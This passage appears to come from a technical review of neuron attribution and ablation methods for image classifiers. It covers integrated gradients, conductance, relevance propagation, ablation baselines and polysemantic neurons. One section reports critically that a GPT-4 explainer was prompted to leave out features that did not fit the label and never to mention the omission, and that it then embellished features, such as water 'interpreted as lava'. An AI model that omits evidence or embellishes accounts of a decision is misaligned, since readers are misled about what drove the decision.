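$$\sum_k C_k = F(x) - F(x')$$

Activation times weight is complete in the last layer, and conductance is complete in any layer through which all the information passes. Activation times gradient generally isn't complete. When a measure is complete, a report can state how much of the score a list of neurons covers. If five neurons contribute 4.0 of a total of 5.0, the remaining neurons contribute a net 1.0, which could be the sum of +6.0 and −5.0. Contributions from two layers shouldn't be added together, because that would count the same score twice.

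Two complete methods can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, because that input limits the output all along the path from the baseline. Another complete method, Shapley–Shubik, switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, which gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective".

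Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the photograph, but this path is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that completeness holds for any other path as well. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that the straight line was the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It gives new proofs that single out integrated gradients under different assumptions, but these proofs give someone who rejects those assumptions no reason to accept the method as the only correct one.

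Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raise a more serious objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that for moderately rich classes of models, a method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. A linear method gives a weighted sum of two models the same weighted sum of their contributions. Integrated gradients is both complete and linear. The theorem is about input features, but the layers after a hidden layer are themselves a model whose inputs are neurons, so the theorem is a reason for caution about neuron contributions too. It matters less in the last layer, where the logits are linear in the activations and the weights show exactly what a change in any activation would do. For other layers, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model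 repeatedly to find out.

### Conductance compared with activation

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four measures on InceptionV1, using ImageNet photographs. For each of 100 photographs and each measure, they took the ten highest-ranked channels, ablated them one at a time and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. They then correlated the measure with the fall. In a separate test, they used each measure to pick the most important channels for five classes and trained a simple classifier on those channels alone. The accuracies are averages over four sets of five classes, so guessing would give 20%:

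| Measure | Correlation with effect of ablation | Accuracy with 5 channels | Accuracy with 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.52% | 60.45% |
| Average gradient along the path | 0.49 | 48.50% | 72.50% |
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 56.94% | 84.39% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.85% | 87.79% |

Activation rank gave almost no indication of which of the ten most active channels mattered most. Differences in activation scale between layers may partly explain this, because the study covered nine layers and apparently ranked their channels together. Ranking channels within a single layer might work better.

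The 0.92 for activation times gradient is less impressive than it looks because, as Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge, their test favours that method. Removing one channel while leaving everything else in place is close to what a gradient measures. Conductance did better at picking channels for the small classifier, but that test concerns what is typical of a class and provides little evidence about any one photograph.

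Ablating a few channels with high conductance was often enough to change the label. It took an average of 3.7 ablations per photograph, out of 5,484 channels, and only three of the 100 photographs needed more than ten. Ablating the ten channels with the highest average gradient changed the label for only five photographs. The paper doesn't report the same test for activation or for activation times gradient, so it remains unclear how much benefit comes from the extra computation that conductance requires.

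### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, take a different approach. They start with the class score and divide it among the neurons of the last layer, then divide each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and so on back to the pixels. If neuron $k$ has the share, or relevance, $R_k$, then neuron $i$ in the layer below receives

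$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i\, w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h\, w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

The fraction is the share of neuron $k$'s total input that came from neuron $i$. For example, the ladders neuron has a relevance of 2.0 for "fire engine". Suppose its activation of 1.0 is the sum of +1.5 from a neuron for parallel bars and −0.5 from a neuron for leaves. The bars neuron then receives a relevance of 2.0 × 1.5 / 1.0 = 3.0 and the leaves neuron receives −1.0. These sum to 2.0, so no relevance is lost between the layers. Biases complicate this because they are part of a neuron's input but don't come from any neuron below.

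As with completeness, conserving the total allows many ways of dividing it. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that divides the score in proportion to the size of each input's effect, ignoring its sign. Applied to the fire engine's margin of 2.0, this rule would give 0.75 to the windows, 0.75 to the red metal and 0.5 to the ladders. The shares add up to 2.0, but the windows would appear to support "fire engine" when they lowered its margin by 3.0.

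The formula also becomes unstable when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. With inputs of +10.0 and −9.9, a relevance of 0.2 is split into +20.0 and −19.8. A common remedy is to add a small number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses $\varepsilon = 1$ in the classification layer and a different rule in the convolutional layers. In this example, $\varepsilon = 1$ would reduce the two values to about +1.82 and −1.80, but their sum would be about 0.02 instead of 0.2, so most of the relevance would be lost and the method would no longer be complete.

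Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different results for two networks that produce the same output for every input. This objection is stronger for pixels than for neurons, since two such networks may have different neurons. It still applies to neurons if the networks are identical up to and including the layer whose neurons are listed, and differ only in how the later layers compute the same function.

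The result also depends on the target class. In *"What is relevant in a text document?"*, a study of text classifiers, the method runs separately for each class, and the relevances in each layer add up to that class's score. A single photograph therefore has a separate list of relevant neurons for each class.

### Lists ranked by relevance

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) ranks the channels behind a single prediction by relevance. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast, an ordinary heat map highlighted the head and other parts of the body. The ranking identified channels for dots, a red spot, black eyes and stripes, with dots contributing most. The researchers also produced a heat map for each channel, showing where it affected the score for this class.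 They named the features by interpreting example images.

Achtibat and colleagues also choose a channel's example images by relevance. They found that the images that activate a channel most strongly aren't always those in which the network uses it. Choosing by relevance can produce several sets of examples for one channel, one for each class it helps to predict. An explanation written from one of these sets would describe what the channel responds to when it affects that class, which is closer to what a reader of the list wants to know.

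*Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) describes a system that works much like listing active neurons, but selects them by relevance instead of activation. It takes the ten most relevant neurons in ResNet-18, looks up their MILAN explanations, notes where in the image they fired, and has GPT-4 turn this information into a short text. People then read the text and chose up to five neurons from a list of explanations. Masking the chosen neurons changed the predicted class in 66% of cases, compared with about 20% when people had read texts from an image-captioning system or a system that answers questions about images and explains its answers.

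This is a weak comparison, because neither of the rival systems uses the classifier's neurons. A comparison with a list ranked by activation would have been more informative. The instructions to GPT-4 also make its text less faithful, because they tell it to leave out features that don't fit the predicted class, such as animal heads for "dentist", and never to mention the omission. This makes the decision look more sensible than the evidence does. A neuron for animal heads with high relevance for "dentist" might be the most important item on the list, since it could reveal that the network relies on something it shouldn't.

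### Contributions across ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues provide the most extensive comparison of contributions and activations in an image classifier. Their method, CODEC (contribution decomposition), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, first computes what each channel contributes to an image's highest logit. It uses the neuron version of integrated gradients with ten steps and sums the result over all positions in the channel's map. Computing this for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at 16 points in ResNet-50 took about 4.1 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of activation times gradient.

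They measured how unevenly the contributions are spread with the Hoyer index, which is 0 if all $n$ channels have values of the same size and 1 if only one channel has a value other than zero:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_k |C_k| \big/ \sqrt{\sum_k C_k^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

For the six fire engine neurons, the index is 0.29 for the activations and 0.51 for their contributions to the margin, because three of the contributions are zero. Melander and colleagues found the same tendency in ResNet-50, where contributions were sparser than activations at every layer and became sparser with depth. Many channels that fire on a photograph therefore have little effect on its score, and a list of activations doesn't distinguish them from the few that have a larger effect.

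A channel can also raise the score at one position and lower it at another. When the positive and negative effects were summed separately, early-layer channels with a large positive effect tended to have a large negative effect too. Such a channel may have a net contribution near zero while strongly affecting the score at several positions. In later layers this link weakened and channels tended to push the score mainly in one direction, so a single number per channel is a better summary there than in early layers.

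These results used the highest logit as the target. Melander and colleagues also tried the margin between the two highest logits. The contributions were about as sparse, but they didn't necessarily come from the same channels. In the fire engine example, the wheels matter for the logit but not for the margin.

### Groups of channels that act together

The next step in CODEC looks for groups of channels that tend to contribute together. Melander and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active components. The input is the list $c$ of an image's channel contributions. The autoencoder turns it into a list of loadings $z$, sets all those below a threshold to zero, and rebuilds the contributions as

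$$\hat{c} = Dz$$

Each column of $D$ represents a group of channels, called a mode, and its entries show how strongly each channel belongs to that group. There are three times as many modes as channels, but only a few are active for any one image. Averaged over the layers, the modes accounted for 85% of the variation in contributions. A second autoencoder, trained on activations, accounted for 84% of the variation in activations.

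The contribution modes matched ImageNet classes better than the activation modes did, especially in the middle layers, even though the autoencoder was not given the class labels. This is partly because the method measures contributions to the predicted class's logit, so they contain information about the prediction that the same layer's activations lack.

Ablation is a fairer test. For each of the 1,000 classes, Melander and colleagues found the contribution mode and the activation mode that best matched the class. They removed the channels with the highest weights in each mode, then compared the loss of accuracy on that class with the loss on a random other class. Contribution modes affected the chosen class more selectively, and removing fewer channels was enough to stop the network from recognising it. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows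 and had little effect on other classes. The effect became much stronger between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network.

In the reverse test, which kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and almost nothing else. Both tests gave similar results for broader categories. Removing the channels of all modes linked to dogs from the later layers left the network unable to classify dogs, while keeping only those channels left it able to classify dogs and little else.

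The experiments support ranking channels by contribution instead of activation, but they concern whole classes. A channel that is essential for most photographs of black widows may have done little for one of them. The modes also can't include groups of channels that lower the score, as the windows neuron does for the fire engine, because Melander and colleagues dropped negative contributions before training the autoencoder.

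### Weaker results on a vision transformer

Melander and colleagues repeated the analysis on ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks. They treated the image patches as positions and each hidden unit as a channel. Contributions were again sparser than activations, but removing the selected units had less effect on the chosen class than in ResNet-50.

The results varied with the part of the network and were best for the token features, the numbers that each block passes on to the next. For these features, activation modes matched the classes more closely than contribution modes did, yet removing them in the deeper half of the network harmed other classes more than the chosen one. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these units represent a class while lowering its score. A unit's activation can therefore be a strong sign that the image shows a certain class without helping the network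 predict that class.

The effects were weaker for the hidden units of the small networks inside each block, which are the neurons researchers usually explain in vision transformers. They were weaker still for the attention layers, which exchange information between patches. One reason is that each block adds its results to its input and passes on the sum, so much of the information bypasses the hidden units. Removing all of these units from one block lowered performance by only about 10%.

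For the same reason, the contributions of these neurons add up only to the part of the score that passes through their layer. A list of such neurons should therefore include the sum of the layer's contributions next to the total change in the score. If the layer accounts for 0.5 out of a change of 8.0, even its largest contributor had little effect on the label.

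## Testing the list by switching neurons off

Outside the last layer, a neuron's contribution is usually an estimate. Ablation tests it more directly by setting the neuron's activation to a fixed value, usually zero, and running the later layers as before to see how the output changes. If the neurons at the top of an activation list represent the features behind a decision, ablating them should change the decision more than ablating others.

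### Removing neurons from the fire engine's score

Suppose "fire engine" and "school bus" are the network's only two classes. "Fire engine" starts with a margin of 2.0, and ablating the six neurons one at a time gives these results:

| Neuron set to zero | Place on the activation list | Margin afterwards | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| road surface | 1 | 2.0 | fire engine |
| wheels | 2 | 2.0 | fire engine |
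| large windows | 3 | 5.0 | fire engine |
| red painted metal | 4 | −1.0 | school bus |
| ladders | 5 | 0 | tie |
| yellow surfaces | 6 | 2.0 | fire engine |

Removing the road or wheels neuron doesn't change the probabilities, because each adds the same amount to both classes. Removing the windows neuron raises the probability of "fire engine" from 88% to 99%. Removing the ladders neuron leaves the two classes tied. The red metal neuron is the only one whose removal alone changes the label.

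Removing the three most active neurons together also raises the margin to 5.0, making the network more certain. Removing the top four returns the margin to 2.0, because the effects of the windows and red metal neurons cancel out. The label would therefore stay the same without these four of the five neurons that fired, but it would change if only the red metal neuron were removed.

Adding a third class could change these results. The wheels neuron raised the score for "fire engine" by 4.0 relative to "fire hydrant". If "fire hydrant" were an option and its score were less than 4.0 behind, switching off this neuron would change the classifier's answer from "fire engine" to "fire hydrant".

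In the last layer before the logits, switching off a neuron always lowers the margin by the neuron's contribution from a baseline of zero, so ablation adds no information beyond what the weights already show. In earlier layers, the fall in the margin can differ from the estimated contribution, so ablation is a useful check on the estimate.

### The neurons behind "ski resort"

In 2020, Bau and colleagues used ablation to find which neurons mattered most for each class in their VGG-16 scene classifier. They set the output of each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer to zero, one at a time, without retraining the network, and measured how much worse it became at telling a class from all the others. The four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

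They ranked the neurons on training photographs, then removed whole groups and tested the network on new photographs:

| Neurons removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects. Guessing would give 50% in this column and 0.27% in the right one. If the network almost never misclassified another scene as a ski resort, 81.4% would mean that it recognised about 63% of the ski resorts. By the same calculation, it would recognise 28% without the top four neurons and 7% without the top twenty.

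The bottom row shows that the top twenty neurons are nearly enough for this one class. A network using only these neurons may still produce many false alarms, since one that recognised every ski resort but mislabelled 45% of other scenes as ski resorts would score about the same. The pattern held for the other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important neurons cut its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

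Such damage barely changes accuracy over all classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a single neuron that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on the same 365 scene classes. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

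These experiments are good evidence that neurons with readable explanations can matter for the output. Bau and colleagues chose the ski-resort neurons by their effect on the whole class, not by their explanations, and the explanations turned out to make sense. But an activation list ranks neurons by how strongly they fire on one photograph. The house neuron may be silent on a photograph of a ski slope without houses, and removing it would then change nothing. A neuron for people might fire more strongly than the snow neuron and have little effect. The experiment doesn't show how far the two rankings overlap.

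### Deleting neurons by their explanations

Hernandez and colleagues started from the explanations instead. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training photographs. Every test photograph had a random class name on it, which was usually wrong. The network labelled 58.8% of these photographs correctly, compared with 69.9% of photographs without misleading text.

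MILAN's descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter" for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Hernandez and colleagues switched off each of these 300 neurons separately and measured how much accuracy fell on photographs without misleading text. They then switched the neurons off cumulatively, starting with those that had reduced accuracy the least when switched off alone. With 13 neurons off, accuracy on photographs with misleading text had risen by 4.9 points.

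When Hernandez and colleagues applied the same procedure to all 1,024 neurons, ignoring the explanations, accuracy rose by less than one point. The explanations therefore supplied useful information that the ablations on ordinary photographs had not. But they didn't show which of the 300 text neurons to remove, and the 4.9-point improvement closed less than half of the 11.1-point gap. That improvement is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the misleading photographs to decide when to stop removing neurons. When they chose the stopping point without those photographs, the gain was 3.1 points.

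Another experiment removed neurons from an ImageNet ResNet-18 based on the wording of their descriptions. Accuracy fell faster when the removed neurons had descriptions with many adjectives or prepositions than when they were chosen at random. Removing neurons whose descriptions combined very different words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes", lowered accuracy less than removing random neurons.

This seems to suggest that a neuron's explanation indicates how important the neuron is. But neurons with adjectives in their descriptions were most common in the early layers, and those with very different words were more common in the late ones. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reports that ablations in early layers did more damage in all three networks tested. The wording may therefore predict importance mainly because it indicates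 the layer. Comparing neurons within one layer would separate the effect of wording from the effect of layer.

### A system that writes up the neurons

Wojciechowski and colleagues' system comes closest to the full procedure of listing a photograph's neurons and reading their explanations as the reasons for its label. In this system, GPT-4 describes the ten most relevant ResNet-18 neurons using their MILAN explanations. To locate each feature, the system divides the neuron's activation map into a three-by-three grid and marks the cells where the activation exceeds half of the map's maximum. It then merges neighbouring marked cells and describes their position with a phrase such as "lower half", or "entire image" if more than six of the nine cells are marked.

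Ten people, five of them researchers who had published on explainable AI, each rated 30 explanations from 1 to 5. They compared the system with an image-captioning model (Show, Attend and Tell) and a model that answers questions about images and explains its answers (NLX-GPT):

| Average rating | Neuron-based text | NLX-GPT | Show, Attend and Tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 4.17 | 3.46 | 4.17 |
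| Easy to understand | 3.71 | 3.65 | 4.32 |
| Convincing | 3.07 | 2.25 | 2.08 |
| Gives insight into the decision | 3.17 | 2.21 | 1.94 |
| Overall quality | 3.00 | 2.21 | 2.03 |

The neuron-based texts were the most convincing, although a score of about 3 is only the middle of the scale. Such ratings measure plausibility. To test faithfulness, Wojciechowski and colleagues had people act on the texts in three ways and recorded how often the classifier's label changed:

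| What people did after reading the text | Neuron-based text | NLX-GPT | Show, Attend and Tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered the parts of the image it gave as reasons | 88% | 60% | 50% |
| Covered everything else | 66% | 84% | 80% |
| Chose up to five neurons to switch off | 66% | 19% | 20% |

A faithful text should produce many changes in the first and third rows and few in the second. The neuron-based text did best in all three, but in two thirds of cases the parts of the image it mentioned were not enough to preserve the label. Switching off the chosen neurons lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.07 and 0.06 for the two alternatives.

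The neuron test gives the new system an advantage. People chose neurons from a list of MILAN explanations, and GPT-4 had written the system's text from MILAN explanations, so people could look for words that appeared in both the text and the list. Readers of the other texts had to guess which explanations matched a phrase such as "a bookshelf filled with lots of books". They could also guess from the class name alone that a "water" neuron matters for "sea", and Wojciechowski and colleagues suspect that such guesses account for most of the other texts' effect. Giving some people only the class name would have shown how much the texts added.

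The 66% result supports choosing neurons by relevance and describing them to people, but it doesn't show that relevance was necessary, because there was no control that used random neurons or the most active ones.

The classifier also had an accuracy of only 41.4% on ImageNet's validation photographs. If it chose many of its labels by small margins, removing five neurons would change them more easily than it would change a better network's labels.

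Non-experts compared the texts with the data GPT-4 had received. They found invented information in 8% of the texts and important omissions in 44%, and judged 58% acceptable overall. Many omissions were intentional, because the prompt asked GPT-4 to keep the text short and readable and to leave out features that didn't suit the class. With Llama 3 70B, an open model, the share of texts with invented information rose to 46%. This check can't detect a wrong MILAN explanation, because a text that repeats the error still matches the data.

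GPT-4 also added interpretations that made the features fit the label. In one example, the classifier had labelled a photograph "volcano", and GPT-4 wrote that the model had detected a gusher of water, ["which could be interpreted as lava"]. The mention of lava makes the list more convincing, although the neuron data contained only water.

### What to put in the neuron's place

Setting a neuron to zero can do more than remove its information. Suppose a neuron's activation $a$ lies between 4 and 6 on every photograph, and a later neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(4 - a)$. The later neuron outputs 0 on every photograph. Setting $a$ to zero makes the later neuron output 4, a value that no photograph produces, and this may disturb the class scores. The first neuron would then look important because of an effect that never occurs in normal use.

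The obvious alternative is the neuron's average over a dataset, which here would keep the later neuron at 0. For the fire engine, replacing an activation with its dataset average changes several results:

| Neuron replaced | Margin after setting to zero | Margin after setting to average |
|---|---|---|
| road surface | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| wheels | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| large windows | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| red painted metal | −1.0 | −0.25 |
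| ladders | 0 | 0.2 |
| yellow surfaces | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Removing the ladders neuron no longer produces a tie. The yellow neuron now appears almost as important as the ladders neuron. Zero ablation can't test the yellow neuron because its activation is already zero. Only the red metal neuron changes the label in both columns.

However, the average isn't always the more natural value. When Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of channels from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, using the average did more damage than using zero. One possible reason is that a neuron for a rare feature usually outputs 0. If it outputs 0 on 99% of photographs and 10 on the rest, its average is 0.1, a value it never takes. Replacing many such neurons with their averages would give the network weak signals of absent features on every photograph. Morcos and colleagues used zero for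 their other experiments, but less damage doesn't prove that a replacement value is better, since removing an important neuron should do damage.

How a neuron is set to zero can also matter. Zhou and colleagues set its incoming weights and bias to zero. Some networks then apply batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel, so the channel may still output a nonzero constant. Setting the final activation to zero avoids this.

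### Duplicates and neurons that depend on each other

A network can have two neurons that do the same job. If the score is the larger of two activations, $\max(a, b)$, and both are 1, removing either one leaves the score at 1. Someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters, although removing both lowers the score to 0. If the score is the smaller of the two, the opposite happens:

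| Score when $a = b = 1$ | Nothing removed | Only $a$ removed | Only $b$ removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a, b)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $(a + b)/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\min(a, b)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing both neurons lowers the score by 1 in every row, but the effects of removing each neuron alone add up to 0 for the maximum, 1 for the average and 2 for the minimum. The effect of removing a single neuron therefore can't be read as its share of the score, unlike a complete contribution. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages each neuron's effect over every order of switching the neurons on, would give each neuron 0.5 in all three cases.

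Training can make duplicate neurons more likely. Dropout, a common technique, randomly switches neurons off during training so that a network depends less on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to dropout by copying information to several neurons. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet, removing a single neuron from that layer did much less damage to the worst-affected class than it did without dropout. If removing a neuron from such a network has little effect, the reason may only be that other neurons carry the same information.

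*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) describes a possible real case in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. It studied five neurons in one layer that seemed to indicate whether the model's answers were reliable. Removing any one of them, or forcing it to 100 or −100, did not change accuracy. Removing all five lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, while removing five random neurons changed nothing. But the test had only 200 questions, so the drop is a net loss of four correct answers. The paper treats this as confirmation that the neurons work as a group, but four answers are too few to confirm that.

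Testing every group of neurons soon becomes impractical as the groups get larger. The last block of ResNet-50 has about 2.1 million pairs of neurons and about 300 trillion groups of five. Zhou and colleagues instead removed one neuron at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a class. Removing five neurons this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. This search can still miss a pair of duplicate neurons, because removing either one has little effect while the other remains.

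Removing a neuron can also change the margin without changing the label. If two ladder neurons each contributed 1.0 to the fire engine's margin, removing one would halve the margin but leave the label unchanged. Recording the margin after each ablation catches this case, but not the case where the score depends on the larger of two activations.

### Does a selective or highly active neuron matter more?

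Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether neurons that respond mainly to one class are the important ones. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3.0 on fire engines and 1.0 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, while one that activates only on fire engines has a selectivity of 1.

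Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time and compared each neuron's selectivity with how much its removal hurt the network's performance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage, mostly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. They warned that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading, but acknowledged that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for features.

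Zhou and colleagues replied that the result depends on whether one measures damage to overall accuracy or to individual classes. In their scene classifier, too, selective neurons mattered less for overall accuracy. But removing them did more damage to the worst-hit class, as removing the bed neuron did to youth hostels. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, since each class had only 200 test photographs and some will do badly by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of neurons in the same way, which did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing single neurons.

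They also tested whether a neuron's responses to labelled concepts could predict which class its removal would hurt most. They trained a simple classifier on how well each neuron matched 1,198 concepts, then tested it on two networks not used in training. It named the right class for 38.67% of neurons, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. A neuron's responses therefore carry information about its effect, but the prediction was wrong for most neurons.

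*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes some of the conflicting results to single ablations, because other neurons may carry the same information. Removing neurons from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising selectivity during training, and found that networks didn't need to learn it and that it sometimes impaired them. This weakens the case that selective neurons are essential to image classification in general, but a network that did learn them may still depend on them for a particular decision.

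A neuron's selectivity for a class also differs from its activation on one photograph. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* compared the two in small networks trained on digits, Japanese characters and clothing. The neurons most selective for a class weren't necessarily the most active on an example of it, and neither group matched the neurons whose removal most harmed the network's performance on that class. The comparison relied on coloured maps of the neurons, so it shows that the groups differ but not by how much.

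The best figure for activation itself comes from the InceptionV1 study by Dhamdhere and colleagues, where activation had a correlation of only 0.07 with the effect of ablating the ten most active channels. This is consistent with the Top Impact results, in which a neuron mattered more on the images that activated it most, because those results compare images for one neuron, while an activation list compares neurons for one image.

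The size of the weights isn't a reliable substitute either. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested individual weights rather than whole neurons. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the tenth whose removal changed accuracy most, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Each neuron has many weights, so this doesn't directly measure the importance of neurons.

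### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly remove groups of neurons that another method has selected. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) looks for groups of connected neurons that represent a concept. Removing these groups from vision transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random neurons. The paper measured accuracy instead of logits because transformers rescale their activations between layers, which can shrink differences in the logits even when the decision changes.

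*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) set selected neurons to zero and, in a separate test, doubled their activations. Both operations changed the probability of the correct class more than they did when applied to neurons chosen by two other methods. Doubling is a useful second test because it should have the opposite effect to zeroing. For the fire engine, doubling the red metal neuron raises the margin from 2.0 to 5.0, while doubling the windows neuron lowers it to −1.0 and changes the label to "school bus". But doubled activations may be just as unnatural as zeros.

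*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of an audio model, removed 26 neurons that were specific to both classical music and jazz. This affected genre classification more than removing 26 random neurons did, and it improved accuracy on country and pop. The neurons had apparently been causing mistakes on those two genres, so a neuron can be important to a network without being useful for every class.

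Random neurons are a weak control for an activation list. After ReLU, many neurons output zero on a given photograph, so switching them off has no effect. Switching off even a list of irrelevant neurons would probably have more effect than switching off a random selection, because the listed neurons were active. A fair control has to use neurons that fired about as strongly as those on the list. Melander and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, between groups of channels based on activations and groups based on contributions, but they tested classes rather than single photographs.

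### Testing the list for one photograph

Someone who wants to know whether the five neurons on an activation list were behind a particular label could run four tests:

1. Set all five to zero and record the margin.
2. Do the same with many random groups of five neurons from the same layer that fired about as strongly.
3. Do the same with the five neurons that have the largest estimated contributions to the margin.
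4. Repeat the tests with each neuron's dataset average in place of zero.

If removing the listed neurons lowers the margin much more than removing the random groups, the list includes neurons that mattered for this photograph. If removing the five neurons with the largest contributions lowers the margin even more, the list leaves out something important. A result that appears when activations are replaced with zero, but not when they are replaced with the average, may come from the replacement value.

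Five neurons can be switched off in only 31 combinations, so it is easy to test them all. This would show, for example, whether the window and red-metal neurons cancel each other out, or whether two of the five are duplicates. It wouldn't reveal a duplicate outside the list, because that neuron would stay on in all 31 tests and keep the margin up.

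## Whether single neurons are the right units to list

An activation list lists and explains each neuron separately, as if each represented something by itself, but a network can also use features that no single neuron represents. The next layer takes input from many neurons together, so it can use such a feature as long as the feature produces a recognisable pattern across several of them.

### Features as directions

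Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, that both respond to dogs and to cupcakes:

$$A = 2\,\text{dog} + \text{cupcake} \qquad B = \text{dog} + 2\,\text{cupcake}$$

Here "dog" and "cupcake" stand for how strongly a photograph shows each feature. Three photographs might give these activations:

| Photograph | Dog | Cupcake | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear dog | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
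| clear cupcake | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| fainter dog beside a fainter cupcake | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

An explanation method would probably label both neurons "dogs and cupcakes", or name only one of these concepts. Neuron A outputs 6 for both the first and third photographs, so its activation alone can't distinguish them. The two neurons together can, because $2A - B$ is always three times the dog's strength and $2B - A$ is always three times the cupcake's. A neuron in the next layer with weights 2 and −1 would respond only to dogs, although no neuron in this layer does.

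That detector gives neuron B a negative weight even though B fires on dogs. The negative weight cancels the part of A's activation that comes from cupcakes. For the clear dog image, an activation list would show B as a sign of dogs, but B's firing lowers the detector's output.

In this layer, a dog moves the pair of activations along the direction (2, 1), and a cupcake moves it along (1, 2). In a real layer, a direction has one number per neuron. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent human-understandable features as directions like these. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point to studies arguing that some concepts need several dimensions or interact with each other. The angle of an edge plausibly needs more than one dimension, because turning an edge by 180 degrees returns it to its original angle.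 The angles therefore form a circle, which doesn't fit along a single direction.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Hernandez and colleagues found a neuron that fires on both dog faces and cupcakes, though MILAN's description of it left out the cupcakes. They describe the two as different objects that look similar, so the neuron may respond to one visual pattern that both share. Whether it counts as polysemantic depends on whether a "feature" means a kind of object or a visual pattern.

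Unrelated words in an explanation don't prove that a neuron is polysemantic. Besides 40 polysemantic neurons, Mu and Andreas found 28 whose formulas joined seemingly unrelated words but whose pictures shared one pattern, such as vertical rails.

Hernandez and colleagues found that ablating neurons with very dissimilar words in their descriptions does less damage than ablating random neurons. They scored each description by the largest distance between the embeddings of any two of its words. A neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes could get a low score if its description mentions only dog faces, so the group they ablated probably lacked some polysemantic neurons. It probably also included some neurons that respond to a single visual pattern but have dissimilar words in their descriptions.

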